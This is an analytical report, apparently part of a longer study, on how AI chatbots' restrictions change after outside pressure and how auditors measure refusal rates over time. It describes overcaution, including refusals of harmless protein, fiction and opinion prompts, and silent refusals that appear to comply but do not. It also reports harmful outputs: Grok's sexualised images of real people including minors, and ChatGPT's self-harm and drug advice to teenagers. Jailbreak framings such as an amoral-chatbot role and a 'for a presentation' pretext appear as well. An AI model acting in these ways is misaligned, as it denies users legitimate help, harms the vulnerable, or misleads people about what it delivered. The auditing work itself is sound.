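An experiment could isolate the effect of training. A developer would make two copies of a model and train one to be more relaxed about sexual, offensive and political content. It would then give both copies the same dangerous requests, first without the external filters and then with them. If the relaxed copy gave more help with weapons than the other, but only when the filters were off, the training would have weakened the model's own refusals and the filters would have blocked the extra help. If it also gave more help with the filters on, content rules and safeguards against catastrophic misuse would be less separate than developers suggest.

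That experiment would not show how managers behave. To learn that, researchers would need to see companies' internal targets for refusals and check whether they exclude refusals about weapons and cyberattacks. Courts and regulators can demand such documents, but outsiders otherwise depend on leaks like those behind the Journal's report. A target that counted all refusals alike would make the claim more credible, even at a company that had not yet weakened any safeguards.

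Researchers could also compare releases instead of companies. Five developers that each release six models give 30 observations, enough to look for cases in which protection against dangerous requests fell one or two releases after content rules loosened. These observations would be less informative than observations from 30 separate companies, because models from one developer share staff, training data and policies. The comparison would also need developers that had not relaxed their content rules, and a measure of how much harm each model could do without its safeguards. Without that measure, a company might appear to have weakened its protection only because it had built a more capable model.

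## Restrictions tightened under outside pressure

Developers also make chatbots stricter after release, often under pressure from people who do not use them. In 2025 and 2026, governments pressed xAI over images Grok made of real people, while parents, campaigners and state attorneys general pressed OpenAI over what ChatGPT told teenagers. Google also tightened Gemini's filters but did not explain why.

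### Grok's undressed images

In January 2026, users of X asked Grok to alter photographs so that the people in them appeared undressed, and it complied. Some of the photographs showed children.

Governments responded quickly. Gold reported in *Elon Musk's Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* that Indonesia and Malaysia had banned the chatbot. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his own two days later.

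xAI first limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers. That cut the number of people who could make such pictures, but a subscription fee does nothing for the person in the photograph. Within about a week, Grok had also become less willing to produce the images for subscribers. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, found that it responded to fewer image requests. Sometimes it described a scene instead of drawing it, or drew a generic figure in place of the person the user had named.

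The new limits were uneven. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, saw fewer bikini pictures on X but found that Grok treated pornographic requests differently in private chats on Grok.com. xAI did not answer Gold's request for comment, so the evidence for the second change comes from outsiders who observed Grok's output.

Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. Researchers agreed that full nudity was rare. They were mainly concerned that Grok had put minors in underwear or bikinis and in sexually provocative poses, which a filter for nudity alone would miss.

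By the Wednesday, the British prime minister's office was welcoming reports that X was dealing with the problem, but the researchers were still finding gaps. It was too early to tell whether the limits would last.

### ChatGPT's rules for teenagers

Pressure on OpenAI took longer to produce results. In the summer of 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as vulnerable teenagers and classified more than half of ChatGPT's 1,200 responses as dangerous. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave alarming advice on drugs, eating disorders*, the chatbot usually gave a warning and then provided detailed plans for drug use, severe dieting or self-injury. If it refused, the researchers could often get the answer by saying it was for a presentation or a friend. ChatGPT asked new users for a date of birth but did not check it.

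The group chose the questions and judged the answers itself, so its figure does not measure what an average teenager would have seen. It does show that the problem was public knowledge by August 2025, when Adam Raine's parents sued.

On 16 September, OpenAI announced plans for parental controls and a system to estimate users' ages. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) promised to put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom where these conflict. The controls arrived on 29 September, about five weeks after the lawsuit. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, block its use at certain hours and turn off image generation. OpenAI also restricted romantic and sexual role-play, graphic content and dangerous viral trends on teenagers' accounts, and promised to alert parents to signs that a child might be planning self-harm. News' *ChatGPT rolls out parental controls*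 (2025) noted that the new rules came after the lawsuit and before a US Senate committee hearing on the harms of AI.

In a post on 16 September about OpenAI's plan for teenagers, Altman argued that chatbots for young people should not flirt or provide content about suicide, and that adults should have the "broadest freedom possible" short of causing harm. A month later he announced the adult mode that OpenAI has since shelved. Separating users by age lets a company satisfy both parents who want a stricter chatbot and adults who want a looser one, if it can tell which users are adults.

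In April 2025, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises families on technology, recommended that nobody under 18 use companion apps such as Character.AI, Nomi and Replika (*AI Companions Decoded*, 2025). In October, three weeks after the parental controls arrived, it acknowledged that ChatGPT's guardrails had improved but still rated the chatbot "High Risk" and advised teenagers not to use it for mental health advice (Common Sense Media, 2025).

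OpenAI then released a "Teen Safety Blueprint" in November 2025, which called for a chatbot to use its under-18 version whenever a user's age was uncertain. The Decoder's *Facing lawsuits, OpenAI rewires ChatGPT for safer teen use* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had announced many of the measures in August. It also described a new lawsuit over the death of Zane Shamblin, a Texan whose parents allege that ChatGPT spent hours approving of his suicidal thoughts. Shamblin was 23, so rules for teenagers would not have covered him.

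On 18 August 2026, about a year after the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, classifiers and settings for accounts known or suspected to belong to people aged 13 to 17. OpenAI extended the parental alerts to eating disorders and updated its rules on how its models should treat minors. Under these rules, ChatGPT should not suggest that it has feelings for a young user, claim to be conscious, or take part in first-person sexual or violent role-play, even if it is not graphic.

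Common Sense Media's research group, the Youth AI Safety Institute, observed in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that teenagers could still choose a "friendly" style and increase ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm, which seems at odds with discouraging them from treating it as a friend.

### Whether the teen version worked

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT's teen accounts in full in July and early August, then repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of account between 25 August and 28 September, so it could compare results from before and after the launch. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which the institute published on 7 October, covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them from before the launch. It rates ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

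Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter standards, which might make it judge harshly. However, the OpenAI Foundation pays for part of the institute's work, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

Before the tests, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that 201 of 390 mental health prompts should get a response directing the teenager to help. The institute compared ChatGPT's responses to these 201 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

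| Response to the 201 prompts | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

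The drop from 77% to 74% is about six prompts and could be due to chance. The change in hotline referrals is less likely to be, though it varied by subject. ChatGPT named a hotline in 63% of its responses about depression before the launch and in 3% afterwards. For suicide and self-harm, the figure fell from 88% to 77%, while for drug use it rose from 4% to 58%.

ChatGPT also mostly stopped asking questions. Before the launch, nearly all its responses to the 201 prompts contained a question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger. Afterwards, 13% did. The new responses were about half as long, which may partly explain the drop.

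The institute's clinicians nevertheless thought much of the advice was sound, and sometimes better than before. When a tester posing as a 13-year-old asked about eating less, ChatGPT refused to name a minimum number of calories and urged her to tell her mother and see a doctor.

The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have updated the underlying model between July and September, so the teen settings did not necessarily cause the changes. However, parents have little reason to care whether a hotline number disappeared because of a setting or a new model. The institute also did not calculate how often its raters agreed with one another.

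ChatGPT refused every romantic or sexual role-play that testers asked for outright, as it had before the launch. It was less consistent about violence. In one test it declined to act out a scene in which a woman threatened herself with a gun, then began the scene in its next sentence. Its answers to 168 prompts about friendship and feelings barely changed after the launch. Robbie Torney, who runs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, said the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

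The launch seems to have made ChatGPT more compliant with homework requests. With the tutoring feature turned off, it suggested the feature in 91% of tests and then completed all 80 assignments, up from about 80% of them before the launch. Parents can schedule hours when new chats start with the feature on, but a teenager can turn it off by deleting a short tag from the message.

### OpenAI's objection

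The institute's most alarming result concerned the alerts to parents. Testers opened more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for a few minutes to an hour. None of the parents' accounts received an alert. The wider tests produced four alerts, all on accounts that testers had used for weeks. Two of these alerts came before the launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure.

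The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for months could disclose a crisis for the first time without OpenAI alerting anyone.

OpenAI disputes this, arguing in a statement to Marketplace (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026) that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded" before the parental controls were fully active. It had told the institute that alerts start working about three hours after a parent and child link their accounts, and it later added this to its help pages. The company also told Engadget that a technical fault may have delayed some messages.

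The institute stood by its interpretation, replying that some of the accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* reports that, before testing, the institute had also checked with OpenAI that the teen features had fully launched. That does not fully answer the objection, because a feature can be live across the whole service while a newly linked account does not yet have it.

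OpenAI's objection is a good reason to disregard the accounts linked for less than three hours. The remaining evidence for the claim about account history is the other new accounts and four alerts, which is too little to establish what triggers an alert. The objection does not affect the results on hotlines, role-play or homework, because none of these depends on an alert reaching a parent.

It also doesn't affect the test of age prediction, in which the institute registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then spent seven days sending about 1,000 prompts about matters such as middle school homework, puberty and summer camp. ChatGPT never switched these accounts to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13 and it acknowledged that age in its answers. The adult testers may have used ChatGPT at times or in ways that made them look older. Even so, a user's statement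 that they are 13 should at least prompt an age check. Every limit that applies only to minors depends on this system, which had earlier classified about 12% of minors as adults.

### The state lawsuits and the limits of late 2026

On 14 October 2026, a week after the institute published its report, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). The states were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

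The states accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. They allege that ChatGPT encourages self-harm, reinforces delusions and has helped people plan violence. They also say that OpenAI weakened its safeguards to increase revenue, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. The courts have not ruled on these claims. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, conceded that "no system is perfect" but said the company had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them (Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026)).

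The suits are weak evidence about whether the August limits work, because the allegations may concern earlier events. The states answer that adding safeguards does not prove ChatGPT is now safe. The institute's tests are better evidence about its current safety than the complaints are.

The lawsuits could still have a larger effect than any test. The states want courts to order changes to how ChatGPT operates, and OpenAI could not withdraw a court-ordered restriction in response to user complaints. *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the states also want to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless the company can ensure that the models share human values. This demand extends a case about children's safety to safeguards against loss of control.

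OpenAI announced further restrictions on 30 October. ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even if a question looked harmless and the user had shown no sign of violent intent. OpenAI's rules already prohibited helping anyone plan violence and limited what ChatGPT could tell teenagers about getting weapons, according to Infobae's *OpenAI restringirá lo que ChatGPT responde a adolescentes sobre armas* (2026).

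The rule is a deliberate decision to refuse some innocent questions. A 16-year-old who asks how a burglar alarm works may now get no useful answer. That refusal would not count as over-refusal, because the rule requires it.

ChatGPT will also give less detail about past mass attacks, including which weapons the attackers used and how they got them, even if the information is easy to find elsewhere. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this applies "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". The limit therefore covers historians as well as people who admire the attackers, although anyone can still ask about the victims or about warning signs. ChatGPT can also end a conversation in which a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may suspend the account if this keeps happening.

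The announcement came 16 days after the eight states sued. OpenAI probably began work on the limits earlier, and Florida had already alleged similar harms from ChatGPT in its June suit. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* linked the new limits to growing scrutiny of AI companies in general. OpenAI also said it had strengthened its age prediction, one of the weaknesses the institute had reported three weeks earlier.

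On 16 November, OpenAI announced measures against child sexual abuse material. ChatGPT already blocked requests for it, and OpenAI permanently banned users who repeatedly broke the rule. Now, after a single request, OpenAI suspends the user's account for 24 hours and shows a warning that directs them to specialist help, according to The Indian Express (2026). The rules on what ChatGPT will produce stayed the same.

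OpenAI also released a classifier that helps other organisations find abusive images. In early tests it flagged 48% fewer images while detecting the same number of abusive ones, which reflects a better classifier rather than a changed threshold. For example, if 100 flagged images had included 20 abusive ones, the new tool would flag 52 and still find all 20, raising the share of correct flags from 20% to 38%.

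The Indian Express connects these measures to the lawsuits, but OpenAI had been working with outside groups for months. In *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), published in April, OpenAI says it drew on advice from child protection organisations and the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah, so officials can influence restrictions without suing.

### Gemini's stricter filters

Google's tightening of Gemini in August 2026 is less well documented. The AI Downside, an anonymous website critical of AI, traces it to a Gemini app update around 26 August. The release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". Users reported that Gemini blocked fiction containing blood or injury and sometimes responded with a crisis helpline. It also reportedly treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk.

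One user ran 26 tests of Gemini's filters and reported that they blocked harmless writing but let through explicit drawings. This is weak evidence, and the site gives two dates for the report. If the report is accurate, though, the update made Gemini stricter without making it much safer.

Developers had similar complaints. Some said that answers in AI Studio, Google's tool for building on its models, vanished partway through even with the safety filters set to "Block none". Users were still discussing vanishing answers in late November. The complaints came from users who wanted looser filters, and Google has not said whether regulators, journalists or its own tests prompted the August update, so the update cannot be counted as a response to outside pressure.

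Tighter restrictions can harm vulnerable users, as an earlier change to Gemini shows. In May 2025, a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro began overriding developers' safety settings and blocking descriptions of sexual violence. Jack Darcy, an Australian developer, had built software that helped survivors turn their experiences into reports for legal use. Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* reports his account that people were cut off while telling their stories, and that a second app, for people with post-traumatic stress, also stopped working. Google confirmed that it knew of the problem but did not explain it.

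### Who pressed, and whom the limits cover

| Tightening | Outside pressure beforehand | Who it covers | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's parental controls, September 2025 | Raine's parents, campaigners, a Senate committee | Teenagers | About 5 weeks after the Raine lawsuit |
| Grok's image limits, January 2026 | Bans in two countries, investigations in Britain and California | All users on X, less consistently on Grok.com | Within about a week of a first limit on free users |
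| ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | Families, campaigners, Florida | Teenagers whom OpenAI identifies | About a year after a public test found dangerous advice |
| Limits on weapons information, October 2026 | Nine states, campaigners | Teenagers whom OpenAI identifies | 16 days after eight of the states sued |
| Limits on details of mass attacks, October 2026 | Nine states, campaigners | Everyone | 16 days after eight of the states sued |
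| Child-abuse warnings, November 2026 | Child protection groups, attorneys general | Everyone | About 7 months after OpenAI's blueprint |

Grok changed fastest, probably because anyone on X could see the pictures it generated and governments could block the service. ChatGPT's conversations with teenagers were private, so outsiders learned about them from bereaved families or from researchers who posed as children. Those researchers' findings were alarming but did not threaten OpenAI's access to a whole country.

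The limits that apply to everyone mostly protect people other than the user, such as someone in a photograph, an abused child or the victims of a future attack, while those meant to protect users from themselves mostly apply to minors. This division follows the argument that adults may take risks with their own lives but not with other people's. There are exceptions on both sides, as the new rule on weapons information applies only to teenagers, although the victims could be anyone, and OpenAI trained GPT-5 to respond more carefully to users in distress, including adults.

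Rules for teenagers also suit OpenAI because they meet the demands of parents and attorneys general but do not affect most paying customers, so they provoke few complaints. Cases of adults who come to harm in conversation with a chatbot have had less influence. Engadget reports that Sophie Rottenberg was 29 when she took her own life in early 2025, and that her mother later found nearly 1,800 pages of her daughter's conversations with ChatGPT. When an interviewer asked Altman about her in the autumn of 2026, he said he was not aware of the circumstances of her death.

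Most of these restrictions are too recent to show whether they will last. ChatGPT's parental controls have been in place for more than a year, and OpenAI has added to them. Restrictions that follow a direct government order can still be loosened. Anthropic introduced a stricter cybersecurity filter after the export controls on Fable 5, then partly reversed it in less than three months. A company that removed parental controls would face pressure from the same parents and attorneys general again, but they may never find out if ChatGPT gradually stops giving teenagers a hotline number. The institute noticed the change only because it had asked the same questions in July.

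## Measuring whether a deployed chatbot has become stricter or looser

The basic method for detecting a change in a chatbot's restrictions is to send it a fixed set of prompts, sort each reply as an answer, a partial answer or a refusal, and repeat the test weeks or months later. The Youth AI Safety Institute noticed ChatGPT's missing hotline numbers this way. If the account and settings are the same in both tests, any difference beyond chance should come from the chatbot. Partial answers need their own category because a developer can loosen or tighten a chatbot by degrees.

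### Comparing two dates

Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot the same 1,000 prompts in March and in June. The chatbot refuses 120 in March and 90 in June.

| | Refused in June | Answered in June | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused in March | 75 | 45 | 120 |
| Answered in March | 15 | 865 | 880 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

McNemar's test uses only the 60 prompts whose result changed. If the chatbot's restrictions had stayed the same, random variation should have moved about 30 prompts in each direction. The test statistic is (45 − 15)² / (45 + 15) = 900 / 60 = 15. An unchanged chatbot would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 15 or more about once in 10,000 comparisons.

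The two totals leave out most of this evidence. An auditor who treated March and June as unrelated samples of 1,000 prompts would get a statistic of only about 4.8, and chance would produce one at least that large about 3% of the time. The same totals could come from a chatbot that refused 120 prompts in March and a different 90 in June. In that case 210 prompts would have changed, and the statistic would be 900 / 210, about 4.3.

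McNemar's test shows whether a chatbot has become looser, but not whether that is an improvement. The developer has corrected mistakes if the 45 newly answered prompts are harmless, but has weakened a safeguard if they are requests for help with explosives. The statistic is 15 in both cases, so an auditor has to count harmless and dangerous prompts separately.

### Why harmless and dangerous prompts need separate counts

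In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence show how badly a combined refusal rate can mislead. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. The prompts in a set ask for the same task, but the first targets an ordinary human protein, the second a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the third a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. The researchers sent each prompt five times to each of 19 models, including three successive versions of Claude Opus.

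| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline prompts refused | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use prompts refused | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All prompts refused | 75.0% | 75.0% | 90.9% |
| Youden's J | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

Youden's J is the share of dual-use prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. It is 1 when the model refuses every dual-use prompt and no harmless ones, and 0 when it refuses both at the same rate. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so almost all the extra refusals from Opus 4.7 were of harmless prompts, even though its higher combined refusal rate makes it look safer.

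Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 23 prompts changed from mostly answered to mostly refused, and none changed the other way. That gives a McNemar statistic of 23² / 23 = 23, far above what chance would be likely to produce. Weidener and colleagues ran the test on individual attempts instead and got 107, but 23 is the fairer figure because most of those attempts were repeats of the same 23 prompts and so weren't independent.

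Youden's J also depends on which prompts are classed as dangerous. The dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, so refusing all of them is not obviously right. For a clearer test, the team wrote 15 prompts that any well-designed model should refuse, and all three versions of Opus refused every one.

Harmfulness ratings can mislead in a similar way. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which compared older and newer models from four families, put refusals in the least harmful category of its scale. Claude scored well partly because it refused so often. A model can improve on this kind of scale just by refusing more often.

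The measured change also depends on the subject of the test prompts. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) counted mistaken refusals and harmful answers separately on ToxiGen, a set of statements about demographic groups. Between small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, mistaken refusals rose slightly, from 6.6% to 8.6%, and harmful answers stayed below 0.12%. But on OR-Bench, larger versions of the same two generations went from refusing nearly all the hard harmless prompts to refusing 3%. An auditor who used only ToxiGen would have missed this loosening, one of the largest on record.

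### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in the spring of 2023

In an early and influential study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. They asked each version 100 sensitive questions that a chatbot is not supposed to answer directly, and labelled every reply by hand. GPT-4 became stricter on these questions, answering 21 in March and 5 in June, while GPT-3.5 became looser, going from 2 to 8.

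These totals limit the possible values of McNemar's test statistic. For GPT-4, between 16 and 26 questions must have changed, so the statistic is between 9.8 and 16, well above what would be expected by chance. For GPT-3.5, between 6 and 10 changed, so the statistic is between 3.6 and 6. The loosening in GPT-3.5 could be due to chance, though OR-Bench later found a small change in the same direction.

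GPT-4 also became harder to trick. When Chen and colleagues added a popular jailbreak that told the model to play an amoral chatbot, GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June. GPT-3.5 answered nearly all of them in both months.

But GPT-4 had also become stricter with harmless questions. The share of 1,506 opinion poll questions it answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%, and it began to reply that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions. OpenAI may have wanted this change, but testing only sensitive questions would not have revealed it.

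The same paper shows how automatic scoring can mislead. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% because the June version had begun to add formatting marks around its code. With those marks removed, 70% of the June version's answers ran, compared with 52% for the earlier version. A program that detects refusals by looking for "I'm sorry" can likewise miss them when a new model declines in different words.

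### AI Watchman

Regular testing can show when a chatbot changed and whether the change lasted, which a comparison of two dates can't. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built AI Watchman, which repeats its test every two weeks. They chose 421 topics, mostly from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, with 20 from research on censorship in China. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on these topics and asked each model to repeat every page. They kept the text fixed so that later edits to the pages could not affect the results.

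The table gives the average share of pages that each system refused or, in the case of OpenAI's separate moderation tool, flagged as harmful.

| System | All pages | Pages on topics sensitive in China |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |

The drop in refusals from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 may have little to do with content, although Dai and colleagues take it as confirmation of OpenAI's claim that the newer model refuses less. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the page in 69.8% of its refusals, and GPT-5 did so in 5.2%. Without those refusals, the refusal rates would be roughly 1.2% for GPT-4.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5. Length may sometimes have been a pretext, since GPT-4.1 cited it when refusing to repeat a page on the persecution of the Uyghurs but repeated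 more than 380 longer pages.

AI Watchman also found changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%, and about a week later GPT-4.1's reached 30%. Texas legislators were passing a bill against abortion medication at the time, and the researchers say the events may be linked but can't establish that they are.

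These percentages make small changes sound large. The rise in GPT-5's abortion refusals came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", and the rise in GPT-4.1's refusals about Israel came from about four pages.

To check whether chance explained the abortion result, the researchers sent some pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page, "Skilled worker". It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and avoided repeating it the other 12. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the regular test had recorded no refusal of that page. The reruns are good evidence that GPT-4.1 was strict about abortion in September, but weaker evidence that it had become stricter, because nobody had sent the same pages 100 times in August.

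Wikipedia pages are a good test of needless refusals, but they provide almost no evidence about how a chatbot handles dangerous requests. If a safeguard against weapons requests had failed and AI Watchman had then recorded fewer refusals, the drop would have looked like an improvement.

### Silent refusals

In the 12 cases where GPT-4.1 avoided repeating the "Abortion" page without saying so, it gave a silent refusal, a reply that appears to cooperate but doesn't do what the user asked. AI Watchman leaves these out of its refusal rates because they are hard to detect automatically. The researchers had to read hundreds of replies to identify the patterns, and decided that the benefit didn't justify adding an automatic check for silent refusals.

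Silent refusals take several forms. GPT-5 sometimes summarised a page or offered a version without the graphic parts. Other replies began to repeat the text, stopped partway and asked whether to continue. When asked to repeat a passage about Taiwan, DeepSeek instead wrote that Taiwan was an "inalienable part of China". The Future of Free Speech, a research group, reports an even less visible kind. When its partners at Princeton University asked for social media posts against a particular view, some models wrote posts in favour of it 22% of the time.

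If a developer replaces blunt refusals with summaries, counting only explicit refusals will show a loosening even if users get no more of what they asked for. OpenAI's safe completions make this error more likely. Treating partial answers as refusals risks the opposite error, because a partial answer to a dangerous question may contain the dangerous part. On RefusalBench's dual-use prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 17% of the time and gave partial answers 64% of the time. A refusal rate doesn't measure what those partial answers contain, so it can't show whether the model was cautious or permissive.

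### Trackers of political refusals

SpeechMap, a public project run by a developer known as xlr8harder, tracks how models respond to requests for controversial political writing. It labels each reply as complete, evasive or a refusal, according to dev.ua's *Developer creates test to "assess freedom of speech" in AI chatbots*. When the project launched in 2025, it reported that OpenAI's models had become more reluctant to engage with political subjects over time. It later began ranking developers by an average of their models' scores over six months, giving recent releases the most weight.

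The SpeechMap project has itself become a source of pressure for looser restrictions. When xAI released grok-4-fast, SpeechMap found that it fulfilled about 78% of requests, while earlier Grok models usually fulfilled more than 90%. xAI changed the system prompt and asked for a retest. The version that reasons before answering then fulfilled 94.1% of requests, and the other version 97.9%. SpeechMap's developer called this the project's first major success. This is one of the clearest recorded cases of a complaint about refusals leading to a looser chatbot, because SpeechMap ran the same test before and after the change.

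Political trackers can miss restrictions that apply to only some countries. For example, a tracker with questions only about American politics would not detect a chatbot becoming stricter about Thailand. For *An Export We Don’t Want*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, asked models for material criticising governments. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict such speech and 14% of requests about countries that permit it. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) warns that users may not realise that the models behind the products they use differ in this way.

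### What breaks the measurement

A model can change while keeping its name, as Grok-4-fast did when xAI rewrote its system prompt. Kireyev avoided this problem in his study of refusals by using conversations whose records gave the exact dated version of the model. However, dated versions may behave differently from the version people use in an app.

Auditors can detect some unannounced updates without testing refusals. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and some developers give outside software access to those probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months and watched for lasting shifts in the probabilities. They found 36 likely changes across 147 services at six of the companies they monitored. An hourly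 check of one service would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

The method can't tell whether a change came from a new safety rule or a new computer chip, and only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, return the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only the model's ordinary output. It looks for prompts where the model is about equally likely to give either of two replies, because even a tiny change to the model then alters how often each appears. An auditor could run a cheap test like this continuously and send the full set of refusal prompts whenever it detects a change.

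Results can also depend on how an auditor accesses the model. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific claim about human populations. One model refused in all fifteen runs through one interface, but the same version gave a score of 25 every time through the API. Many researchers test through the API because it is easier to automate, so they may measure restrictions that ordinary users don't encounter or miss ones that they do.

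The auditor's account can also affect the result, since GPT-6 Astra is stricter with flagged users. An auditor who sends the same dangerous prompts every two weeks could plausibly be flagged, and the chatbot would then seem to have become stricter for everybody.

Classifiers that run separately from the model make it hard to tell what has changed. In RefusalBench, 2,218 of the 2,223 refusals from Anthropic's models gave essentially the same reason, which suggests a filter with standard wording. Weidener and colleagues therefore attribute the refusals to Anthropic's service as a whole rather than to the model alone. With Fable 5, an auditor could miss a block by saving only the text of the fallback answer.

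Random variation limits how small a change a test can detect. Even with the randomness setting close to zero, a model's output can depend on which other requests the computer is processing at the same time. Chen and colleagues measured random variation by putting their opinion questions to each version of GPT-3.5 twice. The answers differed between runs 2.8% of the time for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. They differed between the two versions 27% of the time, so most of that difference was a real change.

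Repeating every prompt would solve much of the problem but is expensive. One round of AI Watchman on GPT-5 cost between $150 and $210, so 100 repetitions would cost at least $15,000. It is cheaper to repeat only the prompts whose results changed, plus some whose results did not, as Dai and colleagues did with their abortion pages.

Auditors who use a model to label replies also have to keep using the same model or relabel the old replies when they change it. SpeechMap replaced its judge, GPT-4o, with the cheaper Grok-4.1-fast and relabelled about 569,000 stored replies. It reports that about 5% of the labels changed, but most of the changes cancelled out, so the overall share of complete answers only fell from 63.8% to 63.6%. Scores for individual developers changed more. Anthropic's fell from 42.9 to 39.3, although none of its models had changed. Without the relabelling, Anthropic would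 have appeared to have tightened its restrictions.

The new judge also comes from xAI, one of the companies that SpeechMap ranks. There is no sign that it favours xAI, which had just lost first place to Mistral. RefusalBench avoided this possible bias by choosing judges from companies whose models they would not be judging. Even reliable judges disagree about borderline replies. The two that Kireyev used gave the same label to 89% of first replies. If one judge labelled the March replies and another the June ones, such disagreement could easily hide or create a difference of three percentage points.

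Published prompts can end up in a model's training data, or a developer can tune a model to do well on them. SpeechMap publishes its questions so that anyone can check its work, but a high score might therefore not carry over to similar questions outside the set. The best models also now score above 98%, which leaves little room to measure further increases. Weidener and colleagues published their 141 main prompts but kept the 15 clearly harmful ones private. They released a digital fingerprint of each private prompt, a code calculated from its text, so that a researcher who later receives the prompt can confirm that nobody has altered it. An auditor who uses both public and private prompts can compare the two scores, and a gap would suggest that the model had been trained or tuned on the public ones.

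### What developers would have to publish

Outsiders can detect that a chatbot has changed, but they usually can't tell what the developer did. Developers could fix much of this by publishing a dated log of every change to the model, the system prompt, the filters and their thresholds, and the rules for sending a request to another model, along with the products and accounts each change affected. With such a log, Dai and colleagues could have checked whether OpenAI had changed its rules on abortion in September 2025 or whether the refusals were a side effect of something else.

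Developers would also have to publish false positives and false negatives together, measured on the same prompts before and after each change. Anthropic did not do this for its 85% figure for Fable 5. Weidener and colleagues want companies that report a refusal rate to also report how well the model separates harmless from dangerous requests. The most useful format would be the one in the March and June example, with one table for harmless prompts and another for dangerous ones, so anyone could run McNemar's test on each.

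The number of prompts matters as much as the refusal rate. Each version of Opus refused the 15 clearly harmful prompts in all 75 attempts, but Weidener and colleagues calculate that the true refusal rate could still be as low as 95.1%. A developer that has changed its rules should score the results under both the old and the new rules, so that newly permitted requests stay in the count.

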